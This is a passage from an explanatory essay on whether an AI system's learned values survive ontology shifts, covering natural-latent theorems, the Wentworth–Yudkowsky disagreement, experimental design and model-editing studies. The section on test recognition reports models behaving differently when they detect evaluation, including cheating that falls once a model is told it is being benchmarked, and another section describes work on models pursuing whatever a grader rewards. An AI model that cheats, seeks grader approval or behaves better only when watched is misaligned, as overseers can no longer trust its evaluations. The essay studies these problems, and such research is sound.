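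On this view, a learned value should mostly survive a change of environment if the new environment calls for an ontology that the system has already used, or one close to it. The value should fail if the new ontology is far from any the system has used, or if the system learns new concepts over a long period in which nothing exercises the value. The usual training may give a language model less practice applying its values across ontologies than applying its knowledge.

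### Concepts that two models must share

The natural-abstraction view's reason for expecting continuity doesn't depend on how the system acquired its values. If some concepts appear in any good model of the world, a system will still have them after it changes models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to identify the concepts for which this is guaranteed.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different latent variables. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. For an ontology shift, Alice can stand for a system before the shift and Bob for the same system afterwards. The question is when Bob's latents must determine Alice's, so that someone who knew the state of the new model could work out the state of the old concept.

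The answer uses two conditions on a latent, given data divided into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The latent mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known. It is redundant if either part alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, divided into well-separated chunks. Any one chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk provide almost no information about those in another.

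Both conditions can hold approximately. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let Λ be a latent that mediates with error ε_med, so that I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med, and let Λ′ be a latent that is redundant with error ε_red, so that H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂) are both at most ε_red. Then

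H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, by another writer, translates the theorem into information theory, where a proof takes only a few steps. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ divides into what X₁ would resolve and what would remain after X₁:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

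The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ almost determines Λ′. The other term can only grow if X₂ is considered along with Λ′, which gives

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

The mediation condition bounds the first term, and the second is small because X₂ almost determines Λ′ by itself. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

Suppose anyone can tell whether a lake in the river basin is full from either the gauges around its shore or a satellite image, so that fullness is redundant. If the new flow model explains everything the gauges and images reveal about each other, its state must determine whether the lake is full, even though the model has no term for lakes. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar argument about time. If one component of a system barely changes over some period while everything else gets scrambled, that component should be an approximate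 natural latent between the beginning and the end. The volume of water in a lake may be such a component over an hour, while the eddies are not.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent would have to be a function of X₂ alone too. A concept without this redundancy might still survive a change of model, but this isn't guaranteed.

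The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data and what to expect from the two parts. But many ontology shifts happen because the old model made bad predictions. De Blanc's agent discovers that its corridor has an extra square, so its old and new models give different predictions of what it will see after a given number of steps. The theorem can still apply to a part of the data that both models predict correctly, but it guarantees nothing about the part that forced the change.

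### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because once she knows it, she learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. But she can't determine the exact bias from either batch. The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often. The second batch usually has the same median, so knowing the second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's median.

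The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. The next table compares it with the bias and two rounded versions of the bias. The 0.058 figure is from Wentworth and Lorell, and the other nonzero errors were calculated by treating the number of heads as normally distributed.

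| Latent | Information the batches still share once it is known (mediation error) | Uncertainty about it that one batch leaves (redundancy error) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | unlimited |
| Which hundredth of the range the bias falls in | almost 0 | about 2.3 bits |
| Which tenth of the range the bias falls in | about 1.0 bit | about 0.3 bits |
| The median of the first batch | about 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits |

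A finer description of the bias accounts for more of the information the batches share, but it is harder to recover from either batch alone. With more flips, Carol could use a finer scale, but she would face the same trade-off. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent, but the approximation can be rough. In the coin example, the batches share about 3.9 bits, and knowing the right tenth accounts for roughly three quarters of that.

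Other latents explain the data perfectly but can't be recovered from it. In the common factor model, which psychologists use, a hidden factor such as verbal ability explains why people's scores on several tests rise and fall together. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) treats this model as a minimal model of a generative neural network and finds that the hidden factor remains indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and the ambiguity in their rotation has been resolved.

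Suppose the scores account for a share ρ² of a single factor's variance. The factor is the sum of g, which the scores predict, and e, which they don't. If everything is normally distributed, g − e explains the scores as well as g + e. The correlation between these two candidates is 2ρ² − 1, which is zero when ρ² is one half. Two learners could therefore explain the same scores equally well with uncorrelated factors. With enough informative tests, ρ² approaches 1 and the ambiguity disappears. An experimenter who wants to apply the natural-abstraction view should check whether a concept explains separate parts of the data and also how well those parts reveal it.

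A looser definition, the "stochastic" natural latent, only requires each part of the data to give the same estimate of the latent as both parts together. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error, so the strict definition would lose no generality. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they added a note that their proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. An edit to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post that contained the failed proof, later announced a new one. The translation theorem doesn't depend on whether the result holds, but the range of concepts it covers may.

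### From the concept to the value

Even if the conditions hold and the new flow model determines whether lakes are full, the system may stop trying to keep them full. The theorem guarantees that some function maps the new model's state to the old concept, but the value circuit may never compute that function. The circuit may keep reading activations that no longer mean anything, while the concept exists elsewhere in the network without influencing choices.

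Translation in the theorem's sense can also reverse a signal's meaning. The new model might represent how empty a lake is, with high numbers for dry lakes. Emptiness determines fullness perfectly, so this satisfies the theorem, but a circuit that treats the new number like the old one will drain the lakes. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation is to compute. An encrypted message and its key together determine the original text, but a circuit that can only add and compare numbers can't recover that text.

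Another difficulty is that training may have attached the value to gauge readings rather than to a full lake. Gauge readings may be redundant too, if the system receives them from both an instrument and a log. The theorem then implies that the concept of a gauge reading survives just as well as the concept of a full lake, so the natural-abstraction view predicts that a system that learned to value gauge readings will keep valuing them. This doesn't help Turner answer Soares's objection that an AI trained to value diamonds will also value their correlates.

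The error terms are also averages over the data. In Carol's case, almost all of the 0.058 bits comes from nearly fair coins, because their median is close to 50/50, while the median for a heavily biased coin is practically certain. A system that optimises hard might steer the world towards the cases that translate poorly, even if the average error is small.

The natural-abstraction view therefore predicts that a value will survive only when combined with one of the other accounts. The translated concept might form in the same place as the old one, where the value circuit already reads it, or training might realign the circuit. Otherwise the system may still understand what it used to value but no longer value it.

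### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth accepts that it isn't enough for concepts to survive. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he looks for the smallest difference in assumptions that would explain why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and settles on natural abstraction. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to use concepts fundamentally unlike human ones, at least where it matters.

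Wentworth then works out what he would believe if he agreed with Yudkowsky. In the extreme case, no faithful translation of a human concept would fit in the AI. Nobody could give it human values, and it couldn't follow instructions reliably, because the words in them would have no counterpart. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would care about its own version of the concept and might replace people with something else that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, could be an exception if it is natural enough to exist even in alien ontologies. Under these assumptions, Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

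Even Wentworth, a leading defender of natural abstraction, doesn't infer from it that trained values will survive. He says only that if natural abstraction mostly works, the technical approaches to alignment become possible again. In the comments on the post, he adds that he doesn't expect current-style training to reliably point an AI where its builders intend. He mentions other ways to do this, such as finding an AI's internal search process and giving it a new target.

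According to a reply to the post, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, an AI may well share our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. It is less likely to share our concepts about possible actions, and much less likely to share "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept. An AI might sort problems by which of seven methods works on them and have no concept of ease, because it experiences nothing like effort. The reply classes human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

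Other participants doubted that this would keep an AI from learning such concepts. An AI that predicts people has to predict what they find easy and what they want, and efficient models of people will probably represent both. One participant added that there is little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble these representations. In the theorem's terms, "easy for this person" may be close to a natural latent, since it shows up in how long the person takes and how many mistakes they make. But "easy for a person" and "easy for me" are different concepts for an AI, and text written by people hardly distinguishes them. A model trained to give explanations that are easy to understand could shift from the first concept to the second when it starts to represent itself as a different kind of thinker.

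If Yudkowsky's distinction holds, then after the same kind of shift, values about external objects should survive best and values whose concepts refer to the thinker's own mind should survive worst. A natural-abstraction theorist who rejects the distinction should expect both kinds to survive equally well, provided their concepts are equally redundant.

### Is convergence a fact about the world or about the data?

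Wentworth and Lorell think concepts commonly converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the possible meanings. Networks contain structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge or graft parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite an investigation by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

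Critics of universality accept much of this evidence but explain it differently. Most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people produced about things they found worth recording. Two models that learn about cars from such data will have similar concepts of a car even if the world has no natural divisions. A model trained only on protein folding or on the large-scale structure of the universe might share few concepts with either.

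Detectors for edges and curves are the best-known shared features and the easiest to explain, because they are close to the most efficient way to encode small patches of an image. There is less evidence that networks share higher-level concepts, and researchers may be more likely to notice the features that match. They have also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which together don't form a natural concept.

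Supporters can reply that models trained on narrow data learn narrow concepts, and that models will converge as their data cover more of the world. Critics answer that even a larger dataset is collected with human instruments, and that physics itself may not have a single set of concepts. Each physical theory works at a particular scale, and what is assumed to exist often changes suddenly between theories. General relativity, for example, has one geometry of space and time, while its Newtonian limit needs separate measures of space and of time.

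The criticism extends to the gas. Temperature is linked to the average kinetic energy of molecules in an ideal gas but has a different physical basis in radiation. The theorem can accommodate this difference because it identifies temperature by what separate chunks of a system have in common, whatever they are made of. Entropy is a harder case. In classical statistical mechanics, it depends on how finely a physicist divides up the possible states, and the laws of motion don't determine that division. Alice and Bob likewise have to agree on how to divide the data into parts, and the theorem assumes this agreement without explaining where it comes from. The criticism casts doubt on the further claim that the concepts people care about usually meet the theorem's conditions and that all capable learners will find them, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong.

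Experiments on present language models can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because these models all learned from human data. If a value survives when a model learns a new vocabulary that also comes from human writing, natural abstraction and shared data explain the result equally well. If the new concepts are instead learned from something else, such as raw sensor records, the shared-data explanation predicts that fewer old concepts will survive. The natural-abstraction view predicts that redundant ones will survive as long as the new model explains the relevant parts of the records.

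### Predictions of the natural-abstraction view

If an experimenter suppresses a natural concept, the model loses something it needs to predict well. The river-basin system should become worse at predicting satellite images from gauges. Further training on prediction alone, with no reward for keeping lakes full, should then restore the concept. Co-adaptation gives no reason to expect the value to recover as well, since this training doesn't use it. If the value does recover, the concept has probably formed again where the value circuit could read it.

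The view predicts that values about things that many separate observations reveal will survive retraining better than values about things that only one kind of observation reveals. Copies trained from different seeds should arrive at equivalent versions of a concept that is redundant in this sense. If their values were attached to that concept before the shift and stay attached, the copies should agree about as often after the shift as before, whereas the fragile-values camp expects more disagreement. Whether the change is gradual or abrupt shouldn't affect the concept, but it may affect whether the values stay attached to it.

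A new environment can remove redundancy. In a delta where channels join and separate with every tide, gauge readings and satellite images may imply different boundaries between lakes. The natural-abstraction view then offers no guarantee. It also offers none if the new model ignores one of these two sources, perhaps because its task doesn't require it to predict satellite images. A flow model trained only to forecast the current at each sluice could do so accurately without determining whether any lake is full.

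## How to tell whether an experiment separates the views

The table gives each view's main predictions for the three kinds of intervention.

| View | Editing out the value's concept | Retraining in new concepts | Changing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values camp | Copies from different seeds diverge, and many follow correlates of the referent | Copies diverge, most of all where the value has several reasonable translations | Copies turn out to have valued different correlates |
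| Mechanism-based view | The value stops working if its circuit reads the concept, and returns when the edit ends | The value survives, goes quiet or gains a new object, depending on what happens to the representations it reads | The value's influence depends on how strongly the new inputs activate those representations |
| Co-adaptation view | The value fails suddenly, then recovers with training that exercises it | The value survives best if the change is gradual and the value was learned in many vocabularies | The value survives if the system has used a similar ontology before |
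| Natural-abstraction view | Prediction gets worse, and training on prediction alone restores the concept | Redundant concepts survive, and so do values that stay attached to them | Nothing is guaranteed where redundancy disappears |

An experiment is worth running if its possible results have clearly different probabilities under the different views. Some results fit every view. For example, if an edit suppresses the lake representation and the river-basin system stops protecting lakes, nobody has to change their mind. The views differ more about what happens afterwards, such as whether the value returns and what kind of training brings it back.

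### How much a result should change a reader's mind

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one view divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds between two views by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

Suppose a reader gives even odds to a robust view and a fragile view, and an experiment then finds that a model's value still follows its referent after an ontology shift. If this result had a probability of 0.7 on the robust view and 0.2 on the fragile view, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and the reader's probability for the robust view should rise from 50% to 78%. If its probability on the fragile view was instead 0.6, the ratio is about 1.2, and the reader's probability should rise only to 54%. The same result is weaker evidence in the second case because the fragile view also made it likely.

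Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the intervention never changed the ontology, perhaps because the model learned to recite the new vocabulary but kept using its old concepts. In that case, the model's value would follow the referent with a probability of, say, 0.9, whichever view is right. The result then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8 on the robust view and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 on the fragile view. The probability of the robust view now rises only to 59%.

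| Probability that the value follows its referent after a real shift (robust view, fragile view) | Chance that the ontology really changed | Robust view if the value follows its referent | Robust view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 | 100% | 78% | 27% |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 100% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 50% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 90% | 73% | 28% |

Doubt about the shift mostly weakens evidence that values survive. Evidence that they fail holds up better, because a value rarely fails when nothing has happened to the ontology. (The calculation ignores damage from the intervention, which could make a value fail for reasons that neither view is about.)

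Repeating the experiment doesn't remove the doubt if every copy receives the same intervention. Suppose the value follows its referent in all ten copies, and the copies are otherwise independent. If the ontology certainly changed, the likelihood ratio is 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000. If there is a 50% chance that it changed in none of them, the ratio is only about 1.08, and the probability of the robust view rises to 52%, a smaller increase than from a single copy. Even on the robust view, ten survivals in a row would be unlikely if the ontology had changed, so the best explanation is that the intervention did nothing.

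A manipulation check tests whether the intervention changed what it was meant to change. A check that raises the chance of a real shift from 50% to 90% restores most of the lost evidence. It has to be separate from the outcome measure, because an experimenter who counts the ontology as changed only if the model's choices change will discard the runs in which the value survived. For the river-basin system, the experimenter might ask where dye released at some point will be an hour later, since the lake model and the flow model imply different locations and the answer doesn't affect any lake.

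A good check shows that the model uses its new concepts to predict or decide something, not just that they can be found in its activations. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers wrote a chosen belief into a language model's activations. The model's recommendation changed as that belief implied, while a random vector barely affected it. This worked only in some layers, with the strongest effect around layers 15 to 22. In the upper layers, the researchers could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer changed the answer.

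### Changed beliefs and changed values

An agent must choose between an 80% chance of saving 100 creatures and saving 60 for certain. It takes the gamble, which saves 80 on average. It then learns that the chance is 50% and switches to the certain 60. This change is belief-mediated, since what the agent values is the same as before.

Even this simple prediction depends on knowing the value well. Suppose that saving n creatures is worth n^α to the agent, so that every creature counts equally if α is 1. Taking the gamble at 80% shows only that α is above 0.44. If α is below 1.36, the agent should stop gambling when the chance falls to 50%, but with a higher α it should continue. An experimenter who had seen only the first choice couldn't tell whether the second one revealed a new value.

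The remedy is to fit the value before the shift and use it to predict choices after the shift.

1. Before the shift, offer the model many choices between outcomes with varied probabilities. Fit a utility function to some of the choices and test it on the rest.
2. Shift the ontology and run the manipulation check. Then measure what the model now believes each option would lead to, using questions that don't ask it to choose.
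3. Combine the old utilities with the new beliefs to predict the new choices.
4. Count the wrong predictions, and subtract the number that the same method gets wrong in a control copy without the shift. Treat the remainder as value change.

Suppose the fitted utilities predict 94% of a model's held-out choices before the shift. After the shift, they predict 70% when combined with the model's old beliefs and 88% when combined with its new ones. In a control copy finetuned for equally long on unrelated documents, they predict 92%. The new beliefs explain 18 points of the 24-point drop from 94% to 70%, and finetuning in general explains 2. The remaining 4 points are evidence of a changed value.

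Unlike the creatures example, an ontology shift requires a translation like de Blanc's φ before the experimenter can predict anything, because the old utilities are about lakes and the options may now be patterns of flow. A bad translation produces wrong predictions that look like value change. Writing down several translations in advance, such as pooled water, slow water and high gauge readings, and testing which best predicts the new choices is safer. If the pooled-water translation predicts best and leaves little about the choices unexplained, the value has followed its referent.

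Language models' choices are regular enough for the fitting step. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven models in four domains, including animals and public policy. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and no model scored below 88.9% in any domain. The prediction step also requires models to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as models become more capable, the utility they assign to a lottery gets closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

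Preferences fitted to one kind of behaviour may fail to predict another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The elicited preferences didn't consistently predict how the models played, but preferences fitted to one game did help predict play in the others. An experimenter who fits a value with survey-like questions before the shift and then watches the agent at work may therefore find a large remainder of unexplained behaviour even if the shift had no effect.

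Abels and colleagues also separate a model's preferences from how well it pursues them, by estimating the preferences together with decision habits such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or sometimes choosing at random. For example, a model that stops planning ahead can look selfish because it no longer accounts for the later benefits of cooperation. New concepts may well make a model plan badly for a while, so step 4 should allow for changes in these habits before attributing a change in behavior to the value.

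Researchers can also run the method in reverse, changing a model's beliefs to find out what it values. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pursue whatever they think a grader rewards. If a model adopts a coding style after learning from synthetic documents that graders prefer it, the model may want the grader's approval, it may have inferred that users like the style, or the documents may simply have made the style more salient. To separate these explanations, they finetuned two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers style A and another authority, such as the user, prefers style B. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second does. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

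To test the measure on models with known dispositions, they trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. An experimenter could use the same contrast to find out what a value refers to before an ontology shift. One copy of the river-basin system would learn that a sluice fills lakes without moving the gauges, and the other that it moves the gauges without filling lakes. If the first copy opens the sluice more often, the value is more about lakes than gauges.

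### An edit that passed the wrong test

An experiment can have good controls and still fail to distinguish a changed priority from something simpler. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, preprint, November 2026) is a clear example. Ji trained small networks to read descriptions of two workshops, only one of which a group can run, and to answer three questions: which workshop the group should choose, which one keeps a promise, and which one helps more people. The networks learned to recommend the promised workshop even if the other would help more people. Ji then tested whether editing the weights could reverse that priority.

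The edit passed on all 12 seeds. In every held-out conflict, the networks recommended the promised workshop before the edit and the larger one after it, whichever workshop came first in the prompt. They still answered both factual questions perfectly and made the right recommendation when the promised workshop was also the larger one. Random edits of the same size reversed the recommendation in only 0.28% of the conflicts.

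Each question activates its own column of weights in the network's first layer. The edit copied the column for "which helps more people?" over the column for "which should the group choose?" When someone asked for a recommendation, the network computed the answer to the factual question instead. Ji calls this task substitution.

To expose it, Ji scored the same answers against a conditional target. Under this target, the network should keep the promise if the other workshop helps one or two more people, and break it if the gap is three or more. The edited networks chose correctly in all of the large-gap cases and none of the small-gap cases. In one small-gap case, an edited network broke a promise to four people to help five.

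Ji chose this target after seeing the results. The edit was originally meant to make the networks favour the larger group every time, and it did, so the conditional test doesn't show that the edit failed. It does show that the first test couldn't distinguish a network that gives promises little weight from one that no longer gives them any. Both would have passed the first test with a probability near 1, so the likelihood ratio between them for a pass was about 1.

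In a second experiment, Ji aimed for a change that substitution couldn't imitate. A network estimates from the descriptions how many people each workshop helps and whether the group has made no promise, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. A separate component then scores each workshop as n + w, where n is the number of people and w is the weight of the commitment. Training gave ordinary promises a weight of about 12 and formal pledges about 24, so this rule favoured keeping both at every gap in the test, though the network's choices sometimes broke ordinary promises. Ji then lowered the weights to 2.5 and 4.5, so the rule should favour breaking an ordinary promise once the gap reaches three, and a formal pledge once it reaches five.

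The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network made the stated choice in both orders, averaged over six seeds.

| Condition | Keeps ordinary promise, gap 1–2 | Breaks ordinary promise, gap 3–6 | Keeps formal pledge, gap 1–4 | Breaks formal pledge, gap 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary weight lowered | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Both weights lowered | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
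| Task substitution | 0.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random edits of equal size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

Task substitution and the edit to both weights score the same at large gaps, so only small gaps can distinguish them. The edited networks that failed to break a formal pledge had misread the number of people, sometimes taking it from a room number in the description. An experimenter who looked only at the choices might have mistaken this failure of perception for a value that resisted the edit.

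Ji's supporting experiments show why factual controls matter too. In one, a training step towards favouring larger groups reversed 97.9% of the conflicts, but accuracy at identifying the larger group fell to 85.2%. Moving the weights equally far towards a network already trained on the new priority reversed only 25%, with no loss of accuracy. In another, an edited image detector found nine of 43 small objects, compared with three for the original. Raising the original detector's confidence scores by a simple formula had exactly the same effect, so the edit hadn't given the detector any new ability to recognise objects.

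These are toy models. In the second experiment, Ji built the scoring rule into the network and knew which weights to change. Nobody knows this for the values of a large language model. The edits also changed the networks' priorities but not their ontology, since the networks had the same concepts of a promise and a beneficiary throughout. The results therefore don't favour either camp. Like these experiments, tests of ontology shift need cases in which the intended explanation and the likely shortcut lead to different choices.

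### Explanations invented afterwards

If the experiment goes well technically and the value survives, the fragile-values camp can say that the shift was too shallow, that the model wasn't optimising hard or that it never reflected. If the value breaks, the robust-values camp can say that it was never a real value, that its concept wasn't a natural one or that the intervention damaged the network. A supporter of the mechanism-based view can explain either result by naming a different circuit.

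Such replies aren't always dishonest. In the example with a 50% chance that the ontology never changed, someone who holds the fragile view and sees the value survive should now think it 82% likely that the ontology never changed, so they can reasonably reply that "the shift was too shallow." If the chance of a real shift was already 90% after a check, the same person should think it only 33% likely that the shift failed. They could still give the same reply, but a failed shift would no longer be the more likely explanation.

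Registering predictions beforehand makes each camp state its objections before it knows whether they will help or hurt its view. For the objection that the shift was shallow, both camps would agree on a manipulation check and the score that counts as a real shift. For the objection that the value was "never a real value", they would agree on a test to run before the intervention, such as whether the value predicts choices in several unfamiliar contexts and follows its referent when a correlate points elsewhere. A value that passes counts as real in the experiment, whatever happens to it later. They would also choose some unrelated tasks and decide how large a drop in performance counts as damage.

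Each camp would then state a probability for every possible outcome, because a likelihood ratio requires probabilities from both. A vague prediction limits how much support a camp can gain. If the fragile-values camp protects itself by giving survival a probability of 0.6, it loses little when values survive, but it also gains little when they break.

Ji's proposal for a follow-up includes some of this. A separate AI agent would propose an edit from the network's weights and predict which cases will change, including side effects, and the experimenter would lock both before scoring anything. Ji also required the unedited networks to score at least 90% on every measure before the test could begin. None of the three development runs met this requirement. In the best-balanced run, networks did much better on large-gap cases if the prompts kept a familiar format. Ji could have used this as a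 reason to relax the requirement but kept it, and the test hasn't yet taken place.

Registration can't exclude an excuse that nobody thought of. If one turns up afterwards and seems plausible, the fair course is to let the result stand and add the new explanation to the predictions for the next experiment. Registration also doesn't help with Ruthenis's suggestion that values might be robust by definition, unless its supporters give some other test of what counts as a value.

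### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in an experiment roughly as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to assume. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best.

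A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell tests from ordinary conversations using the activations of all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the activations hardly predicted which responses would contain such a sign. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested will therefore miss many cases where the model recognises the test.

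Whether a model recognizes a test matters here only if that recognition changes its choices. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war under various conditions. He added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to half the prompts. With it, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in every model.

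The sentence also changed which reasons mattered most. Without it, the probability of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on the answers of 12. Anyone who fitted values to the first set of answers and used them to predict the second would have wrongly concluded that the models' values had changed substantially, though the sentence changed no weights in the networks and taught them nothing about war. If an ontology shift makes prompts look more like a test, this procedure will produce the same false result.

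*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how far models' own values bias their answers, also found that a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that an experiment that was sound for one model may not be sound for the next.

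Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and didn't assign the guesses at random, so the guesses may not explain the whole difference.

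There is also evidence that recognition sometimes has little effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But models often recognise tests without saying so, so recognition itself could still have larger effects.

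A model's ability to recognise tests could bias an experiment on ontology shift towards either view. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may give the approved answer even if its values have changed, which would look like robustness. If it misidentifies what is being tested, its choices may look like the result of a broken value. The intervention can also change how often a model recognises tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. An unfamiliar vocabulary may also reveal the test, because few real users describe a reservoir as a field of flows.

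As a precaution, the experimenter can vary the clue that a case is a test separately from the ontology, as Chupilkin recommends for safety tests in general. The experimenter tests shifted and unshifted copies, and tells half of each group that they are in a test. Suppose the shifted and unshifted river-basin systems both protect lakes in 95% of announced tests, but in ordinary-looking cases the unshifted system protects them 90% of the time and the shifted one 60%. The announced tests alone would suggest that the value had survived intact. If the shift has the same effect with and without the announcement, test recognition is less likely to explain the effect, though a model that recognises every case as a test would produce the same pattern.

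Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition of tests directly. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when tested, and the model then behaved during tests as it did with real users. But retraining can move the representation researchers would need to suppress. Heidari and colleagues compared the direction that separates tests from conversations at several stages of training. It changed noticeably when a model trained only to predict text was finetuned on examples of good responses, then hardly moved in later stages. An experimenter who retrains a model to shift its ontology should therefore locate this direction again in the retrained copy.

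## What editing experiments have shown

Researchers developed model editing to correct facts that a language model gets wrong. Many experiments still edit facts, while others edit moral judgments. Neither kind of edit is meant to change the model's concepts, so the results are only indirect evidence about ontology shift. They help show how far an edit spreads and whether a successful edit reveals where a network stores information.

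### How to edit weights and activations

A widely used weight edit is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a memory that maps a key, k, to an entry, Wk. The key represents the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, and the entry carries information about that subject, such as its city. To make a model place the Space Needle in Rome, an experimenter takes three steps.

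1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record k at the last word of the subject.
2. Search for a new entry, v\*, that makes the later layers produce "Rome".
3. Replace W with W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)aᵀ, where a is a vector with a·k = 1.

The matrix now returns v\* for k. For any other key, k′, its output changes by the same amount multiplied by a·k′, so a key with a·k′ = 0.3 receives 30% of the edit. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a vector a that overlaps little with ordinary keys, but the keys of similar subjects may still overlap with it.

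An activation edit changes a network's activations without changing the weights W. The experimenter runs the network up to a chosen layer, overwrites some of the activations there, and lets the remaining layers compute an output from the altered activations.

### Editing a moral judgment

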